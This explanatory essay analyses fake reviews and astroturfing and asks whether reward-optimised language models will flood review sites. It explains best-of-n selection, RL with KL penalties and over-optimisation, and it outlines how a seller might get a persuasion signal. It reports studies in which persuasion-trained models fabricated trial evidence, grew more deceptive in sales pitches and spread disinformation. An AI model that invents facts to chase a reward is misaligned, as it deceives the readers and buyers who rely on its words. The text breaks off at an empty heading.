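# Reward-Optimised Fake Reviews and Astroturfing, and the Limits of Detection

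## What makes a review or a comment fake

People trust online reviews and comments because they assume these come from other customers or fellow citizens with nothing to sell. A fake opinion is a review, comment or post falsely presented as a person's sincere experience or view. In astroturfing, a company, party or pressure group organises a sponsored campaign to look like the independent opinions of many people. The name comes from Astroturf, a brand of artificial grass, and plays on "grassroots". Both practices are much older than language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but these models have made the writing nearly free. An operator can also train or steer a model towards a score, such as how positive a text sounds or how far it shifts readers' views. Researchers call that score a reward, and reward optimisation is any method that moves a model's output towards higher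 reward, from picking the best of several drafts to retraining the model on the drafts that scored well.

### Why sellers want reviews and where they get them

Online shoppers cannot inspect goods before buying them, so they rely on other buyers' reviews. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, cites surveys in which reviews strongly influence the decisions of around 70% of consumers. Websites also summarise reviews as a star average, a review count and a ranking, which let shoppers compare dozens of listings quickly. A seller can therefore gain by improving any of these, even if nobody reads the reviews themselves. *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* (Yao, Viswanath et al., 2017) cites research on the review site Yelp in which one extra star raised a restaurant's revenue by 5–9%.

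Some sellers fake the reviews themselves. Tripadvisor (2025) attributes 54% of the review fraud it caught in 2024 to "review boosting", where owners, employees or other people with ties to a business praise it. Others buy reviews from a review broker, a business that recruits or runs reviewers. Osborne describes an open trade, much of it on Facebook, where reviewers receive free products or commissions for five-star reviews. Osborne also describes specialised websites that coordinate people or bots.

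### Missing experience, hidden sponsor

A reader who trusts a review assumes that somebody had the experience it describes and that nobody with a stake in the verdict secretly bought or dictated it. If either assumption is false, the review is fake, regardless of who or what typed it.

Regulators judge whether a review is fake mainly by whether it reflects a genuine experience. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's guidance, *Fake reviews* (2025), defines a fake review as one that claims to be based on a person's genuine experience but is not. Experience covers more than purchase, so someone who received the product as a gift can review it, as can a hotel guest who left early because she felt unsafe. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) separates three kinds of falsehood: the reviewer may not exist, may never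 have used the product, or may misstate their experience with it. The rule covers AI-generated reviews, but AI authorship is not itself one of these falsehoods.

Hidden sponsorship usually gets its own category. The CMA bans "concealed incentivised reviews" alongside fake ones, and the British consumer group Which? calls a review fake if the reviewer had no first-hand experience, but only misleading if a real customer had an incentive to write it. The distinction makes sense because an incentive doesn't always change what a reviewer says. Someone who receives a free kettle unconditionally and writes an honest review without mentioning the gift has concealed something readers would want to know, but the review is still sincere. It seems better to call this a failure of disclosure and reserve "fake" for cases where the sponsor bought or dictated the verdict.

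The definition of a fake needs a slight adjustment for comments on public questions, because there is no product to have used. Readers assume that the commenter exists, holds the view, and has no undisclosed sponsor.

### Four cases

If a restaurant customer asks a chatbot to tidy her English before she posts a review, the review is still genuine because the meal and the opinion are hers. Some non-native speakers use chatbots this way, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* Amazon and Trustpilot told reporters that they accept AI-assisted reviews of real experiences, while Yelp requires reviewers to write their own copy. But if the chatbot adds a dessert she never ordered and she leaves it in, the review is no longer genuine because it misstates her experience, even though she didn't mean to deceive anyone.

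The easiest case to classify is a review by someone who has never used the product and hides that they were paid to praise it. Such a review is fake under any of the definitions above. It is also written entirely by a human, so software that looks for machine-written text can't identify it as fake.

A five-star review written in exchange for a refund is harder to classify. The buyer paid with his own money, the retailer's records show a real purchase, and he may well have used the product. The CMA lists this arrangement among its examples of unlawful commissioning. American law treats the offer and the review separately. The FTC's rule forbids businesses to offer incentives for reviews that express a particular sentiment, and FTC staff say that asking the reviewer to disclose the payment does not cure the breach. Yet a buyer who gives five stars to a product he found mediocre has not written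 a false review under the rule, because the provision on false reviews covers his experience of the product, not his opinion of it. Ordinary consumers are also not liable under the rule.

The refunded review is fake under the hidden-sponsor test because the seller set the rating before the buyer tried the product. The definition fits less well when buyers would have given five stars anyway, as some surely would, but readers still learn nothing from their stars because a bad product would have earned the same ones. Disclosure helps only the people who read the text. FTC staff make this point about reviews by company insiders, noting that even a clear disclosure may leave consumers misled if the reviews materially raise the average star rating.

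A supporter who posts a campaign's template under her own name has made a genuine comment, because she is a real person who agrees with it. Using the campaign's words is much like signing a petition, and organisations routinely ask their members to write to legislators this way. The campaign, however, may still hide who is behind it. In 1993 the tobacco company Philip Morris hired the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller, which created the National Smokers Alliance to oppose anti-smoking laws. The alliance looked like a grassroots movement but was funded by the tobacco industry, though the smokers who joined could be sincere. Astroturfing can therefore consist of honest individual comments within a campaign that misrepresents its origins, and counting identical texts will not reveal whether it has done so.

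### Machine-written, false, paid for, coordinated

Discussions of fake opinions often treat these four descriptions as interchangeable. The cases show that they vary independently.

| Case | Machine-written | False | Paid for | Coordinated | Fake opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer has AI polish a real review | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Paid writer never used the product | No | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |
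| Buyer gets a refund for five stars | Not necessarily | Sometimes | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Supporter posts a campaign template | Not necessarily | No | No | Yes | No, though the campaign may be astroturfing |

A text detector is software that judges from the words alone whether a machine wrote them, so it addresses only the first property. Yelp reports that its automated systems filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-generated reviews in 2025. This filtering is consistent with Yelp's policy on authorship, but the total is not a count of fakes. Max Spero, who runs the detection company Pangram Labs, told ABC News that many AI-generated reviews on Yelp seemed to come from people trying to earn the site's "Elite" badge. Such reviews may be made up, but sellers didn't necessarily pay for them. For 2024, Tripadvisor reports its 214,000 removals of AI-generated reviews separately from its count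 of 2.7 million fraudulent reviews. It says it removes AI-generated reviews partly to spare readers a "sea of sameness", a complaint about quality that would also apply to a review an honest customer wrote with a chatbot.

Behavioural detectors use data on accounts, timing, purchases and links between reviewers. Amazon lists relations to other accounts, sign-in activity and review history among the signals it analyses. These are mainly signs of coordination or unusual account use. They could expose a broker's network even if people wrote all its reviews, but they could just as easily flag sincere supporters in a letter-writing campaign. A café owner who praises his own café once from an ordinary account shows few of these signs.

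Consumer law is mostly about falsehood and payment, but platforms often set different rules. The CMA allows a trader to pay for a review if it reflects a genuine experience and readers can see that the reviewer had an incentive. Amazon bans reviews in exchange for money, so an honest, disclosed, paid review can be lawful and still break Amazon's rules. The British and American definitions of a consumer review both concern products and businesses, so they do not cover political astroturfing or comments on, say, a planning application.

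These distinctions affect how one reads the statistics. According to ABC News, The Transparency Company, a firm that uses software to detect fakes, analysed 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. In late 2024 it judged nearly 14% of them, roughly ten million, likely fake, and was highly confident that 2.3 million were partly or wholly AI-generated. Even if all 2.3 million were fake, they would make up less than a quarter of the suspected fakes. The AI count includes only high-confidence cases, and the share has probably grown since, but at that date most of the suspected fakes were not identifiably machine-written.

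### From hired writers to language models

Before software could write passable prose, a seller who wanted two hundred reviews had to find people to write them. Marketplaces for this piecework grew in China, India and the United States, and researchers named the practice crowdturfing, from crowdsourcing and astroturfing. According to Yao and colleagues, it was limited because every review cost money and because hired workers tended to post in bursts that platforms could recognise. Their own neural network produced Yelp restaurant reviews that participants in a 600-person study largely failed to tell from real ones and rated about as useful. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes a system that generated many reviews and kept only those with the desired sentiment, a crude form of selecting text by score. General-purpose language models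 have since made a special system unnecessary. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, by Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), people asked to separate real product reviews from model-written ones were right 50.8% of the time, which is about chance.

### The argument for a flood of fakes

Results like these invite a prediction that reward optimisation will finish what cheap text began. Set out in steps, the argument is:

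1. Reward optimisation makes fake opinions more persuasive.
2. It makes them more profitable.
3. Text detectors fail against it.
4. Behavioural detectors fail too.
5. Enforcement does not deter the people who buy and sell fake opinions.

Therefore fake opinions will overwhelm genuine ones.

The comparison in premise 1 matters greatly because an optimised review might be more persuasive than a clumsy one from a hired writer but barely more persuasive than one from the base model, the same language model before optimisation. In that case, any added persuasion would come mainly from ordinary language models, and optimisation would add little.

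Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. A dull five-star review counts as much toward the star average as a persuasive one. Profit also depends on the cost of getting a review posted and on the survival rate, which is the share of posted fakes that stay visible long enough to influence readers. Even well-written reviews gain a seller very little if they disappear within a day.

Both premises about detection have to be true, because a platform can run both kinds of detector on the same review and needs only one of them to work. The early research supports premise 3 much more than premise 4. Yao and colleagues studied only the review text and set aside the reviewer's reputation, history, posting date and internet address. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems are open to mechanised fraud *if* they do not rely on trustworthy purchase verification. That condition is important, but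 verification has its own gap, because a refunded buyer has a real receipt. "Fail" is also a matter of degree. A detector can correctly flag a high share of fakes (its detection rate) and still be unusable because it wrongly flags too high a share of genuine reviews (its false positive rate).

Premise 5 could be false even if both kinds of detector failed completely. Investigators who have a broker's advertisements, payment records or messages to sellers do not need to recognise a fake from its wording. The FTC rule applies to brokers as well as the businesses that buy from them, and it covers both human-written and machine-written fakes.

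The final step needs a claim about proportions, which none of the premises supplies. Genuine reviews arrive in large numbers. Tripadvisor received 31.1 million reviews of all kinds in 2024 and reports stopping 2.7 million fraudulent ones, though nobody outside the company knows how many it missed. Fakes are also spread unevenly. Five can decide the rating of a new product with six reviews but would hardly change the rating of a hotel with four thousand, so the conclusion could be true of the parts of a site with few reviews and false of the rest.

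## Training a language model towards a reward

A language model writes one word fragment at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it learned in training. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen fragments gives the probability of the whole text, so a model is like an enormous list of possible reviews, each with a probability. Reward optimisation changes these probabilities so that high-scoring texts come up more often. The effect on a fake review depends on what the score measures, because anything the score leaves out can get worse without the operator noticing.

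Scores can come from software, such as a program that rates how positive a text is, or from people. People are too slow to rate millions of drafts, so developers usually collect a limited number of human choices and train a reward model to predict them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI experiment, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed labellers four continuations of a passage, asked them to pick the best, and trained a reward model to give that one the highest score. For pairs of texts, developers usually assume that a person prefers A to B with probability 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the texts' scores. This probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if A scores one point higher.

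### Selecting drafts, copying winners, reinforcement learning

The simplest method is best-of-n selection. The model writes n drafts, the reward model scores them, and the operator keeps the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, classes this as using more computation at the time of writing, since the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same. The operator therefore has to generate n drafts for every text.

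The operator can make the improvement permanent by again generating and scoring drafts, then fine-tuning the model on the best ones. The model later needs only one attempt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this rejection sampling and describes it as widely used but poorly documented. El and Zou (2025) used a version of it for sales pitches in *Moloch's Bargain*. A model wrote competing pitches for a product, simulated customers voted on them, and the researchers trained the model on the pitch the majority chose.

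In reinforcement learning, the model writes a batch of texts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring texts more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The adjusted model then writes the next batch, so after many rounds it can produce texts that the base model would almost never have written. Best-of-n can only find texts that the base model already produces occasionally.

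### The objective and a toy case

Reinforcement learning on a score alone can ruin the writing, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. If p(x) is the base model's probability of writing text x, and q(x) is the new model's, the standard objective is to choose q so as to maximise

average reward under q − β × KL(q‖p)

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over texts that the new model writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The number β sets how heavily divergence is penalised, so a small β lets the new model diverge further to increase its reward.

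This problem has an exact solution:

t(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The target distribution t multiplies each text's base probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z, the sum of these products, so that the new probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that t is the best possible model for the objective. Substituting t into the objective turns it into β log Z − β KL(q‖t). Only the KL divergence depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals t. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Because the formula multiplies base probabilities, a text the base model could never write still has probability zero, however high its reward.

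Suppose a model can write only three reviews of a kettle. The flat one ("It boils water") has probability 0.70, the measured one ("Boils fast, but the lid is stiff") 0.25, and the gushing one ("The best kettle ever made!") 0.05. A sentiment scorer gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the base probabilities are multiplied by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives weights of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Dividing by their sum, 1.75, gives new probabilities of about 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. At β = 0.5, the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 54.6, and the probabilities become about 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, so the gushing review goes from least likely to most likely.

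Each additional unit of reward requires a larger increase in KL divergence than the last. Raising the average reward from 0.35 to 0.81 (β = 1) takes 0.25 nats, and raising it by a further 0.57 (β = 0.5) takes another 0.85 nats.

Best-of-n generates n drafts and keeps the one with the highest reward. In this example, picking the best of four drafts gives probabilities of about 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19, with a KL divergence of 0.46 nats from the original model. The usual formula for that divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 0.64. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is only an upper bound. It is too high here because drafts often tie when there are only three possible texts. The divergence rises slowly with n, reaching about 6 nats at a thousand drafts and about 10 at 60,000, so selection becomes an impractical way to reach extreme scores. In the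 experiments of *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), best-of-n needed almost 10,000 drafts per request to approach the theoretical limit at the high end.

### Sentiment, persuasion, sales and recommendations

People who warn about "optimised" fake reviews rarely specify the reward. At least four rewards are plausible, and optimising for each would produce different reviews.

**Sentiment** is the easiest reward to compute, because software can score it without human raters. Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and used its score as the reward for continuing passages of fiction. Reinforcement learning raised the score, but the model needed the KL penalty to stay coherent. They also trained a model on 5,000 human choices of the most "positive and happy" continuation, and labellers preferred it to the classifier-trained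 model in 77% of comparisons. Part of the gap may come from applying a product-review classifier to fiction, but the classifier's scores clearly differed from the labellers' judgements of what was positive. The labellers were also not judging whether the text would persuade anyone.

Persuasion rewards measure how far a text moves a reader's view. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a model played the prosecutor in historical criminal trials at London's Old Bailey, and its reward was the rise in a simulated juror's stated probability of conviction. The trained models became much more convincing to that juror, but they also fabricated more than four times as much evidence per case. False information and misrepresentation were among the tactics most associated with larger shifts in belief, but so were honest tactics such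 as logical appeal. The reward counted only the size of the shift, so it gave the models no incentive to prefer honest tactics. The trained models also became worse at recognising that their own claims had no support in the evidence, so some of the fabrication was not deliberate in any useful sense.

Even in a review of an invented experience, made-up details can hurt the seller because they can be wrong in ways that a genuine buyer will notice, such as mentioning a feature that a kettle does not have.

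**Clicks and sales** are rewards based on behaviour rather than stated opinion. Meta reported the largest test of this kind in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025). It trained a reward model on past advertisements that differed only in wording, so any difference in clicks came from the text or from chance. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, the language model trained with this reward achieved a click-through rate of roughly 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for a model trained only to imitate good advertisements, a relative gain of 6.7%. The trial involved open advertisements rather than fake opinions, but it shows that a behavioural reward can work outside the laboratory.

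Clicks and successful persuasion do not always lead to sales. In the shopping experiments of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), telling a chatbot to promote sponsored products greatly increased how often people picked them. But it affected which product people chose more than whether they bought, as the sales rate stayed between 30.3% and 38.7% across conditions, with no significant differences.

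Fake reviews can also target **recommender systems**, the software that decides which products a shopper sees. *Shilling Black-box Review-based Recommender Systems through Fake Review Generation* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case of using reinforcement learning to produce fake reviews. The reward included how much a review changed a simulated recommender's predicted rating for a product. When that change was the only reward, the model produced strings of praise words that no shopper would take for a review. For musical instruments, these strings moved the most vulnerable recommender's predictions by an average of 0.67 stars. Readable reviews moved them by 0.36 stars, and moved predictions by less than 0.1 stars on two recommenders that also used the identities of users and products. Retraining the recommenders on such reviews cut the effect by more than half in every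 case, and often by over 90%. The experiment did not use a live site or measure shoppers' decisions, so it is evidence of weaknesses in certain software but provides little evidence about persuasion.

### Over-optimisation

All these rewards are proxies for what the operator really wants, usually money or votes. Optimising a model heavily for a proxy eventually stops serving that goal and can work against it, which researchers call over-optimisation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it.

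Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its score "gold". They used this model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimised a language model against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

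The curves followed simple formulas. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the gain in gold score was

- d(a − b × d) for best-of-n
- d(a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The constant a governs the early gain and b the later decline. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the text is no better than the base model's. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula on experiments with up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

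A reward model's score can be wrong in two ways. The first is random noise. If the score is the true quality plus random error of equal variance, a draft that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better. This noise wastes effort but does not make the text worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the actual decline in quality mainly to a second kind of error, which arises when the language model produces text unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after it has stopped helping.

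Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. The KL penalty worked much like stopping early and gave no better result at any given distance, although the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings. A larger language model also gained less from optimisation than a smaller one. The researchers compared only two sizes, but if the pattern holds, optimisation would add less to today's far stronger base models, which would count against the first premise of the flood argument.

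Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curve and studied how far over-optimisation can be delayed. Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the KL penalty can fail altogether if very large errors in the reward are not rare enough. A model can then earn an enormous reward while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured did not seem to have this problem, though they think future ones might. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round helps less than the one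 before.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proved for a simplified model that the true gain grows at best with the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. A seller therefore cannot make up for too little feedback by optimising more, and adding feedback increases the gain very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. The paper's experiments over that range fitted the prediction closely, but log M without the square root fitted almost as well in several tests, so the exact curve is less certain than the slow growth. As in the 2022 study, a large model supplied the preferences in place of people.

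### Why maximal praise can persuade less

The kettle example can show the same rise and fall. Suppose the reviews' real persuasive values are 0 for the flat one, 2 for the measured one and 1 for the gushing one. The operator cannot see these values and optimises for sentiment, as before.

| Model | Flat | Measured | Gushing | Average sentiment | Average persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
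| β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 1.91 | 1.08 |

At first, persuasion rises with praise because probability shifts from the flat review to the other two. Probability then shifts from the measured review to the gushing one, and persuasion falls while sentiment keeps rising. If the operator could reward persuasion directly, the measured review would have a probability of 0.93 at β = 0.5.

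Real reviews probably behave somewhat like this. A superlative contains no information about the kettle, whereas a stiff lid is something people notice by using it, and admitting a small fault makes the rest of the review easier to believe. Reviews influence purchases, but the most positive ones do not necessarily influence them most, and readers tend to be wary of them. The best amount of praise probably varies by product, so a fixed rule such as "mention one fault" would also be a proxy that an operator could optimise too far.

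### Where a seller would get the signal

An operator who wants reviews that persuade buyers, not just praise the product, needs data on what persuades. Sales are the obvious source, but collecting enough data takes a long time. If 3% of a listing's visitors buy and a new review raises this to 3.2%, a seller would need about 118,000 visitors for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 500 visitors a day, comparing two reviews would take over fifteen months. This assumes a relative increase of 6.7%, the size of Meta's gain in clicks, which is generous for one review among dozens.

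Sellers on a marketplace also can't normally show different reviews to different visitors. They can compare sales before and after a review appears, but prices, seasons, search rankings and competitors change in the meantime. Even Meta, which could randomise, trained on clicks because purchases, which it called "far noisier", were too sparse. Meta also had years of advertisers' own experiments to learn from, and no seller has anything similar for reviews.

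Noise alone does not rule the method out. Aouad and colleagues found the same slow improvement when random noise reversed about a third of their labels, so a reward model can learn from many comparisons that are individually unreliable. This favours a large review broker over a single seller, because the broker could pool results from thousands of listings. The broker would still have to separate the effect of a review's wording from the effects of other differences between the products.

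Paying people to compare drafts is quicker. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write in a simple style with 5,000 such comparisons, a number that a small business could afford to collect. But people asked which review would persuade them are not spending their own money, and they often disagree. On the sentiment task, the researchers' choices matched the hired labellers' only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

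Simulated readers cost even less, and most operators would probably use them. They also suit political astroturfing, where there are no sales to count. El and Zou trained models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. When they tested one of the sales models on real people, participants preferred its product descriptions to the untrained model's 56.2% of the time, so at least some of what persuades simulated customers also persuades real people. However, participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and the descriptions were sales copy, not fake customer reviews.

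## How much more persuasive the optimised text is

The first premise of the flood argument compares the text a model writes with reward optimisation to the text the same model would have written without it. Researchers have seldom measured the difference in persuasiveness on real people. The largest experiment to do so used political conversations, so its results need some adjusting before they apply to product reviews.

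### Choosing the most persuasive reply

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three survey experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured a model's persuasive effect as the difference in average final rating between people who talked to it and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

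To optimise the replies, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a participant's view. Each time a participant wrote something, a language model drafted at least 12 replies, and this reward model picked the one with the highest predicted shift, a method called best-of-n selection.

Selection raised the persuasive effect of two open models, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, by an average of 2.32 percentage points. The smaller model's effect rose by about half, from about 6 points to 9, which put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. This is the best evidence for the premise because it compares the same model with and without selection and measures the effect on real people.

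Models that their developers had already trained extensively gained much less, an average of 0.63 points across versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Choosing among 12 drafts made no measurable difference to these models in the second experiment, but choosing among 20 added 0.80 points in the third. The researchers suspect that such models write much the same reply each time, so there is little to choose between. They also think selection could help more if it compared drafts written under different instructions, which theirs did not. Still, the result agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger model gained less from optimisation, and is probably a better guide to today's models than the Llama result.

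A simple instruction did about as well as the reward model. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Anyone with an ordinary chatbot can get that gain by adding a sentence to the prompt. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added just 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. Comparing an optimised model with a carelessly instructed one would therefore overstate what optimisation adds.

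### Training on simulated buyers, voters and readers

El and Zou trained models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, which are closer to reviews than conversations are. They started from two small open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with about 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini played twenty simulated people, who judged pairs of texts. They were an odd audience that included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou trained the models on the winning texts, and in a variant also trained them to predict the simulated people's comments.

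El and Zou's main claim is that training a model to win over an audience makes it less honest, but two of the three pairs of figures in their abstract combine results from different models or training methods. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain comes from Llama trained on winning pitches alone, and the rise in deception comes from Llama trained on comments as well. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but the gain comes from Llama, while the harms come from Qwen, whose own gain with that method was only 2.4 points. The third pair, a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, comes from a single model and method. Their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, has the same mismatches.

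The table below gives matched figures. "Gain" is how far above 50% the trained model scored when simulated people chose between its text and the untrained model's. "Flagged" is the share of texts in which GPT-4o, used as a checker, found misrepresentation (for sales) or figures missing from the source material (for elections and social media).

| Task | Model | Flagged before training | Gain, winners only | Flagged after | Gain, winners and comments | Flagged after |
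|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.91% | +0.08 | 1.43% | +0.52 | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 2.28% | +6.26 | 2.41% | +5.93 | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 5.70% | +2.41 | 6.97% | +3.04 | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 5.08% | +4.16 | 6.41% | +4.87 | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 1.66% | +5.44 | 3.97% | +7.51 | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 7.78% | +2.82 | 6.64% | +2.43 | 5.53% |

The "increase in sales" means that Llama's trained pitches won 56.3% of contests in which simulated customers had to buy one of two products. It is not an increase in the ordinary sense, because the customers could not choose to buy nothing.

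The harms also vary more than a reader of the abstract would expect. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in a test set of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two runs it flagged the same share before and after training. Qwen's pitches became somewhat more misleading but hardly sold better, and Llama's social media posts contained fewer invented figures as they grew more popular. When El and Zou replaced the characters with bare demographic profiles, the gains in persuasiveness persisted and Llama's misrepresentation rose more clearly, from 2.44% to 3.58% with the comment-based method, but election disinformation did not change on average. Optimisation often made the texts less honest, but the figures show no steady rate at which honesty falls as persuasiveness rises.

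The most useful result for the first premise is El and Zou's small test of product descriptions on real people, because it compares the same model before and after optimisation on static commercial text. People preferred the trained Llama's descriptions 56.2% of the time, which closely matches the rate in simulation. But only 38 people took part, each judging about 24 pairs, and El and Zou's significance test treats all 925 judgements as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than they report. A side-by-side comparison also draws attention to differences in wording that a shopper who sees only one of the texts would not notice.

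### Persuasion and accuracy

The political experiments show a similar loss of accuracy. Selection made the open models 2.32 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that lies persuade better than the truth. When they told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims seemed to matter more. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, false ones gave no extra advantage. They suggest that a model pushed to supply more facts also gets more of them wrong. Wei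 and colleagues did link false information to larger shifts in belief, but they measured those shifts in a simulated juror.

Readers do not seem to penalise the errors either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI systems and human persuaders competed to change strangers' minds. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If the same is true of reviews, invented details do a seller little harm among shoppers who have never handled the product, though the experiments included no one comparable to the genuine buyers who could spot them.

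A reward model could in principle subtract points for false claims, but it is uncertain whether this would make the text much less persuasive. Imitating successful conversations made the Llama models 4.9 points more accurate without significantly changing how persuasive they were, so greater accuracy does not always reduce persuasiveness.

### Advertisements and product pages with real customers

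Field experiments measure people's behaviour instead of asking them what they would buy. The largest to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning is Meta's advertising trial, in which the click-through rate rose by 6.7%. Jiang and colleagues' standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 13%, so the true gain could be very small. Advertisers could reject or edit the model's suggestions, and those with the optimised model created 18.5% more variations of their advertisements. Because Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, some of the improvement may come from the larger number of variations. The starting model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which left more room for improvement than a current model would.

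*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026), also conducted with Meta, reports much larger gains. A language model wrote variants of human advertisements, a model trained on past experiments ranked them, and the language model used the ranking to write improved versions. The researchers then ran 40 AI versions against 10 human ones in a live test that gradually moved traffic towards the better performers. The best AI text drew 45.1% more engagement, such as clicks, than the best human text. In two further experiments, the leads were 46.7% and 36.2%.

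These leads do not measure the effect of optimisation alone, because the AI had four times as many attempts as the human writers. The best of 40 texts will usually beat the best of 10 even if both groups are equally good. The top six performers were all AI versions, which would happen by chance about 24% of the time with groups of these sizes. The leads are too large for chance to be a likely explanation of the whole result, but the test included no AI texts written without the ranking model, so it cannot show how much the ranking contributed.

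The text that the ranking model scored highest finished 43rd out of 50. The model was still useful, because its top 30 included five of the six texts that beat the best human-written one, but Lee and colleagues needed live traffic to find the winners. A seller of fake reviews can also use a ranking model but lacks the live test. On this evidence, a seller who posted the highest-scoring draft could easily post a bad one.

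*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured actual purchases in randomised experiments on a large international shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. AI-written product descriptions raised sales by roughly 2–3%. The platform did not optimise the text for sales, so this is closer to an estimate of what an ordinary language model adds. Across the platform's other uses of AI, effects on sales ranged from nothing detectable in advertising to 16.3% for a customer service chatbot. Returns and customer ratings did not get worse, which suggests that shoppers were not buying things they later regretted. Some of the gain may have come from clearer information, especially for buyers reading in a second language, and a fake reviewer who has never seen the product can offer little of that.

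None of these experiments measured what shoppers bought after reading optimised fake reviews. Measuring this in a live shop would mean deceiving customers about real purchases, so this gap in the evidence may last. The closest evidence so far concerns text that openly comes from a seller, which readers presumably trust less than a review from another customer.

### Short posts by strangers

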